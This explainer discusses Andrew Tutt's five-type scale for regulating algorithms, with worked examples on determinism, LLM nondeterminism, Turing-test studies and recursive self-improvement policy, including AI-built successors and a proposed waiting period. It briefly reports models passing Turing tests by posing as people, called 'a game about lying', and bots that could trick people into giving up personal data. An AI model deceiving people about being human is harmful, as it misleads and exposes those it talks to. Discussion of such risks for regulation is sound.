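# Andrew Tutt's Five-Type Scale of Algorithms in "An FDA for Algorithms"

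## The article and its five-type table

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. In his 2017 article "An FDA for Algorithms", the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency to regulate algorithms in the United States. He modeled it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. The agency would, among other tasks, sort algorithms into classes so that it could examine a few closely and leave the rest alone. To show how the sorting might work, Tutt drew up a table of five types, numbered 0 to 4. The scale runs from programs that only follow fixed instructions to programs that can produce better learning programs than themselves. The table takes up less than a page of the forty-page article, and Tutt adds only a few sentences about it.

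Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* appeared in volume 69 of the *Administrative Law Review*, starting at page 83, with the table on page 107. Tutt was then an attorney-adviser in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. In a note on the first page, he states that the views are his own and not necessarily the department's. He has since become an appellate litigator at the firm Arnold & Porter, with three Supreme Court wins according to the Federalist Society's profile, *Andrew Tutt*.

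Tutt's proposal circulated for about a year before the journal published it. A working paper, Tutt (2016), also titled *An FDA for Algorithms*, appeared in March 2016 on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), a site where scholars post drafts. On April 2, Yale Law School held a conference on hidden decision-making by computers, "Unlocking the Black Box", whose participants Tutt thanks in the published article. In *Accountable Algorithms*, written for the conference, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued that disclosing a program's code would often not settle whether its decisions were fair. Because there are two versions of Tutt's paper, some writers date the proposal to 2016 and others to 2017. O'Brien (2022) answers no in *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?*, but credits the "FDA for algorithms" to Tutt's 2016 paper.

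Tutt gives the agency three roles, from mildest to most severe. The first is setting standards, and the five types belong to this role. The agency would classify algorithms, publish standards for their design and performance, and work out how coders, distributors and users should share liability for harm. In its second role, it could require disclosure, ranging from having outside organisations certify a company's code or training data without revealing trade secrets to making the company publish technical details. In its third, it could require approval before anyone deployed certain algorithms in certain applications. For example, the maker of a self-driving car might have to show that its algorithm matched the safety per mile of a typical vehicle driven in 2012, and a cruise-control algorithm might be approved only for highways.

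### Programmed and learning algorithms

Tutt's argument starts from a difference in how programmers make algorithms. He describes most programs as straightforward, in that the programmer anticipates the inputs, writes down what should happen for each, and can find a fault by going back through the instructions. Some very impressive systems are not much more complicated than that. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, ranks a web page by counting the pages that link to it, giving more weight to links from pages that many others link to. Much of the achievement was getting this to run over the whole web of the day, 26 million pages, in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

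Tutt's other example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched through its possible moves and the replies to them, six to eight moves ahead, and picked the move that led to the best position. The hard part was judging a position without playing the game to its end. The designers did this with more than 8,000 "features", which are pieces of information that the program takes into account, and they created or tuned most of the features and their weights by hand. Tutt compares the result to a Swiss watch.

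With a learning algorithm, the programmer tries to make the program good at learning the task rather than at performing it. Tutt's simplest example is a spam filter. Anyone can guess that an e-mail is suspect if it has an executable file attached or contains the words "Nigerian Prince", but it is very hard to say exactly how much each clue should count. So the programmer supplies e-mails that people have marked as spam or not spam, along with a list of possibly relevant clues, and the algorithm calculates the weights that best separate the two groups. In a more ambitious version, the programmer leaves out the list of clues. The filter gets the full contents of tens of millions of marked e-mails, and the training determines which information matters and how much.

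Tutt sees both the promise and the danger in that last step. He illustrates it with Giraffe, a chess program from 2015. Giraffe formed its own features for judging positions while playing against itself, whereas Deep Blue's designers had supplied a finished set. By Tutt's account, after 72 hours of training Giraffe was at least comparable to the best expert-designed programs, some of which people had been refining for decades. Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, falls between the two chess programs. Its engineers chose the features, which were the outputs of many smaller language and search algorithms. They then trained it on thousands of old quiz questions with the right answers to determine which combinations of features to trust.

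The line between programmed and learning algorithms is therefore not entirely sharp, since people can choose both the features and the weights, only the features, or neither. Tutt concedes in a footnote that any algorithm, even one that people wrote line by line, can become too complex to predict effectively. He claims only that learning algorithms can be "almost impossibly complex", while the others are often easier to understand.

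### Predictability and explainability

Tutt expects learning algorithms to become harder to predict and explain as they grow more sophisticated. He defines an algorithm's *predictability* as a measure of how difficult its outputs are to predict, and its *explainability* as a measure of how difficult its outputs are to explain. Read literally, these definitions are backwards, since the most erratic program would score highest for predictability. A few paragraphs later, however, Tutt uses the word in its everyday sense when he worries about algorithms that are "insufficiently predictable".

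Prediction happens before the program produces an output, and explanation happens afterwards. Watson's best-known mistake shows a failure of both. In the final round of one *Jeopardy!* game, the category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The human players wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. Tutt calls this an error that even the worst human player would never have made. IBM's engineers could afterwards offer only possible causes. Watson's training had led it to give little weight to category titles, there are towns called Toronto in the United States, the Canadian Toronto has a baseball team in the American League, and Watson may have had trouble connecting Chicago's airports with the war. The engineers did not really know which of these caused the error, and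 they had no ready way to prevent it from happening again.

Predictability and explainability can also vary separately, as one of Tutt's examples from medicine shows. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it found that the drug worked far better for erectile dysfunction, an effect no one had predicted. Once people have discovered what a drug does, they can sometimes, but not always, explain the mechanism easily. A crash involving a self-driving car raises only the question of explanation. Investigators might want to know whether the car hit someone because of a critical error or because it was minimising total harm, as its designers had programmed it to do. Until they know, they cannot say whether the output was a mistake.

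Neither definition includes a unit or a method of measurement. Tutt lists "satisfactory measures of predictability and explainability" among the things the agency would have to work out, and he calls the problem knotty.

### The five types

Tutt introduces the table by suggesting that an agency could develop categories for algorithms and vary its scrutiny with their complexity. With fine enough categories, he writes, most programs would never need a federal review. The agency might, for instance, use predictability, explainability and general intelligence to sort programs into types, and scrutinize only "the most opaque, complex, and dangerous types". It would leave alone programs with "relatively deterministic and predictable outputs", which he takes to be the great majority. The table that follows is titled "A Possible Qualitative Scale of Algorithmic Complexity".

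| Type | Nickname | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | "White Box" | Entirely deterministic; merely a pre-determined set of instructions |
| Type 1 | "Grey Box" | Non-deterministic, but people can easily predict and explain the non-deterministic characteristics |
| Type 2 | "Black Box" | Has emergent properties that make its characteristics difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| Type 3 | "Sentient" | Can pass a Turing test, meaning that it has reached or exceeded human intelligence |
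| Type 4 | "Singularity" | Capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it has reached the "singularity" |

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. Emergent properties are, roughly, behaviours that no one programmed and that arise from training or from the interaction of parts. Tutt never defines the term, which the journal misprints as "emergent proprieties". In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Recursive self-improvement means that a learning system produces better learning systems, which then produce better ones. "Singularity" is the popular name for the point at which this begins.

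The definitions do not quite match the three criteria Tutt announces. Predictability and explainability separate Type 1 from Type 2, and general intelligence defines Type 3. Type 4 depends on self-improvement, which is not one of the criteria. Learning is not one either, and no row of the table mentions it, although Tutt spends much of the article's first part on the difference between algorithms that learn and those that do not. He says this difference matters more than whether an algorithm appears intelligent.

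Tutt offers the scale as one possibility, introducing it with "for example", and leaves the real classification to the agency. He gives little guidance on applying it. He discusses PageRank, Deep Blue, Watson and Giraffe at some length but assigns none of them to a type. Otjacques (2019), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, reprints the table, including its misprint, and states that machine-learning algorithms "typically belong to Type 2". That is a natural reading of Tutt's warnings about machine learning, but the judgement is Otjacques's. Tutt himself regards the spam filter as a basic machine-learning algorithm.

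Tutt also attaches no duties to the types. He does not say at which type scrutiny would begin, or whether a Type 2 algorithm would need disclosure, testing or approval before sale. The article does give some concrete sample standards, but Tutt arranges them by what the algorithm is for and does not link them to the five types. For instance, an autonomous car's algorithm would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, with 95% statistical confidence, and an algorithm that screens job applicants could not underrepresent any protected class by more than 20% in the pool it favours.

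The most consequential omission is harm. The table has no column for danger, and none of the five definitions refers to it. Yet Tutt writes in his introduction that the agency could classify algorithms "by their design, complexity, and potential for harm", and he counts harm through misuse as well as in ordinary use. The abstract of the working-paper version of *An FDA for Algorithms* gives the same three criteria and lists classification first among the powers he wants the agency to have. The sentence that leads into the table also includes the word "dangerous".

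Otjacques thought it relatively easy to match each type with some risks, but risk depends heavily on what people use a program for. Tutt himself notes that an algorithm that predicts which films people will watch, or which soap they will buy, is not necessarily dangerous when it fails, while one that drives a car or assists in surgery may kill people. If a film recommender and a surgical system are equally hard to predict and explain, both are Type 2, and an agency using only the table would have to treat them alike.

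## White, grey and black boxes tested on real systems

The types in this table come from applying Tutt's wording of Types 0, 1 and 2 to the programs in his article, and are not his own placements. The spam filter appears twice because the article describes two versions of it.

| Program | What determined the features | What determined the weights | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Designers | A fixed formula applied to the links | Type 0 |
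| Deep Blue | Designers | Designers, mostly by hand | Type 0 |
| Spam filter with a list of clues | Programmer | Training | No exact fit |
| Spam filter without a list | Training | Training | Type 2 |
| Watson | Engineers | Training | Type 2 |
| Giraffe | Training | Training | Type 2 |

PageRank is the easiest to place. The same set of links always produces the same ranking. Although nobody could rank the whole web in their head, anyone can predict that a new link from a popular page will push a page up, and an engineer can see why a page ranks high by looking at what links to it. But Otjacques counts PageRank as part of artificial intelligence and machine learning, which the same paper puts mostly in Type 2. Google later added machine learning to its search engine, so the engine as a whole has to be classified separately from PageRank. Tutt quotes Edmond Lau, a former member of the search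 team, who wrote that a senior colleague had resisted using machine learning because it makes it hard to explain why one result ranks above another.

Deep Blue is harder to classify. Its designers made most of its features by hand, but they could not have foreseen its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Type 2 covers algorithms that are difficult "to predict or explain", and if difficulty with either is enough, Deep Blue arguably belongs there. The case for Type 0 is that its designers could explain a move afterwards by going back through the positions it had searched and checking which features had raised or lowered each score. Giraffe's moves are also hard to foresee, but its features are patterns of numbers that formed during self-play, and nobody gave them names or meanings. The two chess programs are therefore about equally hard to predict, but Deep Blue is easier to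 explain.

Some parts of Watson were ordinary hand-written code. One looked for puns, partly by relying on the show's habit of putting them in quotation marks, and an engineer could easily have predicted what it would do. The learned part, which weighed the results of all the others and produced "Toronto", was harder to predict. Tutt calls it "miserably difficult, if not impossible" to work out what Watson will do with a new question. But he adds in a footnote that Watson gave its Toronto answer a very low confidence score. Anyone who saw the score would have known not to rely on the answer, so people could sometimes predict that Watson was likely to be wrong without being able to predict its answer. The scale can't record this, though it could matter a great deal to a doctor or a driver.

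The simpler spam filter fits none of the five types. After training, it adds up the weights of the clues in an e-mail and compares the total with a threshold. The same e-mail always gets the same result, and a user can see which clues caused it. The filter resembles Type 0, but Type 0 is "merely a pre-determined set of instructions", and nobody determined these weights in advance. It cannot be Type 1, which is for non-deterministic algorithms, or Type 2, because it is easy to explain. Stretching Type 0 to include it would also bring in much larger learned programs that are just as repeatable.

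The filter also supports Otjacques's objection to Tutt's claim that the way machine-learning algorithms learn and reason is "almost entirely alien". Otjacques calls this "only partly right", because how predictable the results are depends on the specific algorithm. Otjacques still adopts Tutt's scale and recommends it as usable without a deep understanding of computer science. But the objection counts against putting machine learning in Type 2 as a rule, even with the word "typically", because the type of a spam filter depends on the specific filter.

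### Determinism and predictability

The definition of Type 0 treats determinism and predictability as the same property, but a program that gives the same output every time can still be very hard to predict, and one that uses chance can be highly predictable.

Estimating pi with random points is a standard example of the second kind. Take a square with sides of length 1 and draw a quarter circle of radius 1 around one corner. The quarter circle covers π/4, or about 0.785, of the square. A program can place points in the square at random, count the share that falls inside the quarter circle, and multiply by four to get an estimate of pi. With 10,000 points, the standard error (the typical size of the miss) is

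4 × √(0.785 × 0.215 / 10,000) ≈ 0.016.

About 95% of runs will therefore give an answer between 3.11 and 3.17. This fits Type 1 because, although nobody can predict where the next point will land, anyone can calculate the likely error beforehand and work out that four times as many points would halve it.

Most programs get their "random" numbers from a fixed calculation that begins with a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The same code is therefore deterministic and belongs in Type 0 if the seed counts as part of the input, but belongs in Type 1 if it does not.

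The opposite case is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). The rule involves no chance. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.96, then 0.1536, then about 0.5200. Suppose a second run starts from 0.4000001. If x is written as sin²θ, each step doubles the angle θ, because 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore also doubles the gap between the two runs' angles, which starts at about 0.0000001 radians. Twenty-three doublings multiply the gap by about 8.4 million, to roughly 0.86 radians, or 49 degrees. Since x goes all the way from 0 to 1 within 90 degrees, the two runs then bear little relation to each other.

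The rule is Type 0 by any reading of the wording, and it is perfectly explainable because anyone can retrace the steps. But if the starting value comes from a measurement with an error of 0.0000001, nobody can forecast the thirtieth step. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

### What no checker can do

In that example, the difficulty comes from not knowing the starting value exactly. Computer science has a more basic result that holds even when people know the program and its input completely. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input, and no program can solve it in every case.

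The University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem* gives a short proof using a few lines of code. Suppose someone has written a checker that always gives the right answer. A second programmer can use it to write a contrary program, which takes the code of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. The contrary program then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own code, it stops only if the checker answered that it runs forever, and runs forever only if the checker answered that it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

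Nothing in this proof involves chance or learning. The programs in it are all "pre-determined" sets of instructions, and many other questions about what programs will do are undecidable too. (A real computer has a finite memory, so in principle one could check every state it might get into, but for most programs there are far too many.)

In the slides of *Algorithms and the Law* that cover what this means for law, Desai applies the result to software failures. Detecting a potential crash is an undecidable problem, so no tool can "detect all possible crashes in all programs". Under the next heading, "Not a Free Pass", Desai explains why it can still be worth demanding proof that software is safe. Even if no general testing tool is available, people can ask a developer to commit to building the software in a specific way and then verify that the developer did so. For such methods, Desai points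 to the work of Kroll and colleagues, who had argued that disclosing code is often not enough.

The theorem only rules out a single checker that works for every program, so it is still possible to prove things about a particular one. A program that counts down from ten and then ends will obviously stop, and engineers who write critical software can keep to simple structures so that such proofs remain possible. An agency like the one Tutt proposes would mostly deal with particular programs, and it could reject a program whose maker had not proved the necessary property. Undecidability is therefore a weaker objection to regulating algorithms than it first appears. It does show that an algorithm can be deterministic, as the definition of Type 0 requires, and still be unpredictable.

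### Neural networks that repeat themselves

The overlap between Type 0 and Type 2 matters most for neural networks, the learning programs behind Giraffe and today's chatbots. A trained neural network consists of a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights, and a fixed series of calculations that combine them with the input. If nothing disturbs those calculations, the same input gives the same output.

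A large language model uses such a network to calculate a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is normally partly random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

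For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a version of Qwen3, a Chinese model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

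The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added up the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The company found that the order changes between runs mainly because the server is busier at some times than others. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. A common explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. But the company found that a chip repeating the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time, and that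 a language model's calculations normally avoid the operations that would make the order vary in this way. If the server received exactly the same requests from everyone, it would produce exactly the same outputs. An individual user neither sees nor controls the other requests, so for that user the answers vary unpredictably. Whether the system is deterministic therefore depends on what one counts as its input, as with the seed in the pi program.

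The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition stayed the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical, but the new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, and the faster of two repeatable versions took 42 seconds. Later that month, LMSYS, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), described how it had built the method into SGLang, its software for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so that answers are repeatable even at temperatures above zero.

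These variations can matter more than a different name for Feynman's birthplace. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* studies models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In its experiments, changing the batch size, or the number or version of the chips, could significantly change the responses. Small rounding differences in the first few tokens could grow into different lines of reasoning and affect how often the model was right. This resembles 4x(1−x), where a tiny difference at the start also grows step by step.

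Suppose a company runs its model with all these fixes. The model is now "entirely deterministic", as Type 0 requires. It also fits Type 2, because nobody wrote its abilities into it and nobody can reliably predict its answer to a new question. The fixes make its answers repeatable, but no easier to predict the first time. Type 2 is the much more useful description for a regulator. If an agency took the first row of the table literally, fixing the order of some additions could be enough to exempt some of the most complex programs in existence.

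Determinism helps more with explaining a system's behavior than with predicting it. Engineers can reproduce a failure exactly, then change one part of the input at a time to see what makes the failure go away. If the output can vary on the same input, they need many runs to tell the effect of their change from the effect of a busy server.

### Access to the code and tools for explanation

The nicknames are also confusing because software testers already use the same words for something else. In white-box testing, the tester can read the program's code. In black-box testing, the tester can only enter inputs and look at outputs, and grey-box testing falls in between. These terms describe the tester's access, so the same program can be a white box to its maker and a black box to everyone else.

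Tutt's types are meant to describe the algorithm itself. A simple pricing formula that a company keeps secret is a black box to an outside tester but Type 0 on Tutt's scale. By contrast, anyone can download and inspect all the weights of the Qwen model in the Feynman experiment, so it is close to a white box for testing purposes, but it behaves like Type 2. Publishing the code or weights would help outsiders understand the pricing formula much more than the language model.

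A program that people can read in full may still be too large to understand. Otjacques gives the example of a decision tree, a branching series of tests that leads to a decision. If the tree has thousands of branching points on hundreds of levels, printing it on a poster is unlikely to help anyone understand the decision. Otjacques also describes research suggesting that smaller models are not always easier to understand, since much depends on whether the factors in the model make sense to the user.

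One tool that helps with this, discussed by Otjacques, is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016. It shows which parts of an input counted most towards a particular output. If a program predicts that a patient has the flu, LIME lists the symptoms behind the prediction, and the doctor can judge whether they make sense. In another example, two programs sorted texts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One was more accurate, but LIME showed that it was relying on irrelevant words, so Otjacques concludes that the other deserved more trust. Here, explaining past outputs also helped users predict future ones, since it gave them a reason to expect the more accurate program to fail on new texts.

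It is not obvious whether a tool like LIME changes a program's type, because it changes what people know about the program but not the program itself. If Type 2 means that a program is impossible to explain even in principle, a new tool cannot move it to another type, although it may show that someone misclassified it. But the definition includes programs that are "difficult or impossible" to explain, and difficulty depends on who is trying and what tools they have. By that reading, a program can move from Type 2 to a lower type without any change to its code. This seems the better reading for a regulator, who needs to know what people can find out about a program now. It also fits Tutt's comparison with medicines, whose workings can also become clear later.

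That reading has some awkward results. LIME's explanations only have to hold for inputs similar to the one in question, so a user might be able to explain thousands of outputs and still not understand the program as a whole. The agency would have to decide what share of outputs people must be able to explain, and how well, before the program leaves Type 2. It would also need to record which tools its examiners used and when, and re-examine the program as the tools improved.

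## The "Sentient" and "Singularity" types

The scale sorts algorithms into Types 0 through 2 by how they behave and whether people can follow them, and into Types 3 and 4 by what they can do. Becoming harder to explain therefore does not make an algorithm Type 3, and a Type 3 algorithm would remain Type 3 even if somebody explained it completely.

### Three meanings in one type

Type 3 combines three different properties. Its nickname, "Sentient", refers to the capacity to feel, for example, pain. Its test, the Turing test, measures how well a machine imitates a person. Tutt also equates passing the test with having "reached or exceeded human intelligence".

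A dog can almost certainly feel pain but cannot hold a conversation and does not have human intelligence, so a being can have feeling without the other two properties.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks one up whenever a judge types something. It would pass any Turing test of that length without being intelligent, because all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the replies. Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. Still, it would be both Type 0, because it is "merely a pre-determined set of instructions", and Type 3, because it would pass the test.

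A program could match people at every intellectual task and still fail the Turing test by answering honestly when a judge asked whether it was a machine.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, reply that objections like Block's understate how much competence a fluent conversation takes. In their view, the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social group, which depends on the judges as well as the machine, rather than a general ability to think. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model could use the slang and state the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

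### Machines that pass

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a Turing test with 284 participants: 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research subjects. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. A machine that nobody could tell from a human would therefore be chosen as the person half the time.

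The machines included two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 (with 405 billion weights). In some games, the researchers gave these models a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With this prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games. They picked Llama in 56%, which was not significantly different from half. Without the persona, they picked GPT-4.5 in only 36%.

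Careless judges who guess at random would also produce a score of 50%, so the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. ELIZA won 23% of its games, so the judges could tell at least some machines from people. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adds a third study with a 15-minute limit and concludes that at least three models pass. It also confirms that the models do not pass robustly without the persona.

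Segersven and Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is much less Finnish text to train on. In May 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.2 in 36 games with no time limit, some of which lasted over an hour and a half. They let the model write its own role prompt so that its success would depend less on the researchers' skill. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges often mistook colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human. The study counted the model as passing because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But with so few games, judges who could spot the human 60% of the time might quite easily have got only 17 of the 33 decided verdicts right.

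Other versions of the test give other results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. When the partner was a bot, players recognised it 60% of the time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used speech instead of text, human judges were right about 73% of the time.

Whether these machines passed depends on the pass mark, which Tutt's table does not give. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often treat this prediction as the standard, although *Who are you?* points out that it was not part of the test. If an agency adopted it, GPT-4.5 would pass even without the persona, because the judges were right in 64% of those games. If the agency required machines to be indistinguishable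 from people, GPT-4.5 would need the persona.

### A rule triggered by Type 3

A rule that took effect at Type 3 as written would have applied to GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 by 2025. The agency would also have had to declare, based on five-minute chats, that both had "reached or exceeded human intelligence". The best reason to doubt that inference is that the persona prompt changed the model's manner and raised its score from 36% to 73% without changing its weights or whatever intelligence they contain.

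The prompt also makes it unclear what the agency would be classifying. If it classified each product as sold, a company could take its product out of Type 3 by removing a few paragraphs of instructions, and a customer could put them back. Tutt writes that the algorithm "can" pass, which suggests that a model is Type 3 if any prompt enables it to pass. This is the safer reading, but the agency would have to search for such prompts, and it could never rule out that a model that failed would pass with a better one.

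The Turing test measures how well a model can pass as a person, which a regulator might care about. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says that models seem to be very good at it. Bergen worries that people could use such bots to get strangers to hand over their social security numbers or vote for a particular party. A rule against bots that pose as people could sensibly use a Turing test. Testing a model on a wide range of tasks would be better for a rule about general intelligence. Conversation is poor evidence for a rule about sentience, since a model can learn to talk about pain from what people have written about it.

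### Recursive self-improvement, then and now

Tutt writes that a Type 4 algorithm could rapidly improve itself beyond anything people could understand. He says many futurists fear this, "looking twenty to forty years ahead" (2037 to 2057, counting from 2017). He himself calls it "probably a long way off".

In a footnote, Tutt acknowledges that people disagree about which algorithm would count as the singularity. He lists three schools of thought, which he associates with Ray Kurzweil (accelerating technological change), Vernor Vinge (a point beyond which nobody can foresee events) and I. J. Good (an "intelligence explosion"). Tutt adopts what he takes to be the majority view, that the singularity would come from an algorithm that makes itself smarter. But he adds that the word originally referred to the creation of "intelligences greater than our own". By that older meaning, an algorithm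 that had "exceeded human intelligence" would already have reached the singularity at Type 3.

AI has since begun to improve the training of AI, at first in small ways. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, scores it, and builds on the best ones. It made one of the main calculations in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. People chose the problem, decided how to score the answers, and put the result to use. A gain of 1% is also far from an explosion, since it would take 69 generations of models, each saving another 1%, to halve the training time.

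AI's part in the work has grown a great deal since then. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies, only four years after models could barely write a coherent line. But research also involves choosing what to try and judging whether it worked. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

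In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In it, Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum, rather than something that is either happening or not. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to make the calculations on their chips more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, and that model the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

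Tutt's definition does not say where on this spectrum Type 4 begins. AlphaEvolve qualifies under a loose reading, because a model helped produce a more efficient way to train models. If Type 4 requires the full loop, no system had reached it by November 2026. This stricter reading better fits Tutt's fear of runaway improvement, but it would give an agency no reason to classify a model as Type 4 until the model no longer needed the people the agency regulates.

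### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's speed limit would apply earlier. A company that had trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. The limit would apply even if the new model could not run the whole loop alone.

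The rule restricts one use of a model, whereas Tutt's scale classifies the model itself. The rule would also apply to a company that kept a model to itself and used it only to build the next one. In his abstract, Tutt proposes requiring approval before companies distribute or sell certain algorithms, and this company would be doing neither.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. This delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days almost indescribably inadequate.

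The effect of a wait is hard to guess because research continues during it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and calls the idea promising but the period too short. The two estimates are not independent, since both come from models by the AI Futures Project, which published Lifland's post, and Lifland stresses the high uncertainty. But both are well below the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier hoped a slower pace might provide.

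David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects to the whole plan. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks argues that requirements such as audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September, he had said that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

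The point about costs is fair against audits and risk assessments if a law extended them to small firms. It is much weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to significantly more capable frontier models and would cost the companies that build them the most. Liability is also an awkward substitute here. It makes a company pay after its product has harmed someone, and a model that is helping to build its successor inside a laboratory may have no customers yet.

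### Whether the types form one ladder

An algorithm could reach Type 4 without passing through Type 3, although numbering the types from 0 to 4 implies that each one lies beyond the last. For example, a program might do nothing except design learning programs. It would try thousands of variants, keep the one that learns best, and use it to run the next search. If this kept working without human help, it would be recursive self-improvement, yet the program might not be able to produce a sentence, let alone pass a Turing test. Giraffe does not go this far, because its learning method stayed as its programmer wrote it.

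A self-improving program would not necessarily be more dangerous than the types below it. Its improvements might soon run out, or might only make it better at a harmless task like sorting photographs. The scale would still place it above a chatbot that could impersonate millions of people.

The order roughly matches the history of large language models. They were black boxes first, passed Turing tests by 2025, and in late 2026 were doing much but not yet all of the work of building their successors. However, this is a fact about one family of programs and does not follow from the definitions. These models' usefulness for AI research also depended much more on their ability to write code than on learning to chat like a shy young person.

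An algorithm can also belong to two types at once. GPT-4.5 with its persona fits both Type 2 and Type 3. An agency that recorded only the higher number would not record that nobody can reliably predict or explain its answers. If somebody later found a way to explain them, the algorithm would still be listed as Type 3.

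## Why scrutiny was to rise with opacity

Tutt's case for closer scrutiny depends on whether people can predict and explain an algorithm, and a Type 3 or Type 4 label could hide whether they can. He argues that learning algorithms are both valuable and hazardous because nobody writes out their behavior in advance. They can solve problems that no programmer could, but they can also fail in ways that no programmer expected. If an algorithm is not predictable enough, "it could be more dangerous than we know". If it is not explainable enough, people may not know how to correct it.

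His main example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot did not brake for a tractor-trailer that turned left in front of it. Several explanations circulated. The radar and cameras might have missed the trailer, or the software might have failed to distinguish its white side from a bright sky. The software might also have mistaken the trailer for an overpass or a road sign, or identified it correctly but too late to stop. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and until the company knows which explanation is right, it cannot be sure it has fixed the other cars.

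Tutt grants that people are often unpredictable too. But humans evolved to understand one another, and they have no such head start with algorithms.

### Responsibility after the harm

The usual remedy for a dangerous product is a lawsuit by someone it has hurt. Tutt expects this to work badly for algorithms because responsibility will be hard to measure, trace and assign.

Measuring responsibility for harm requires a standard of conduct. Courts have a workable idea of negligence by a person, but not by an algorithm, such as one that makes a car cause a small collision to prevent a worse one.

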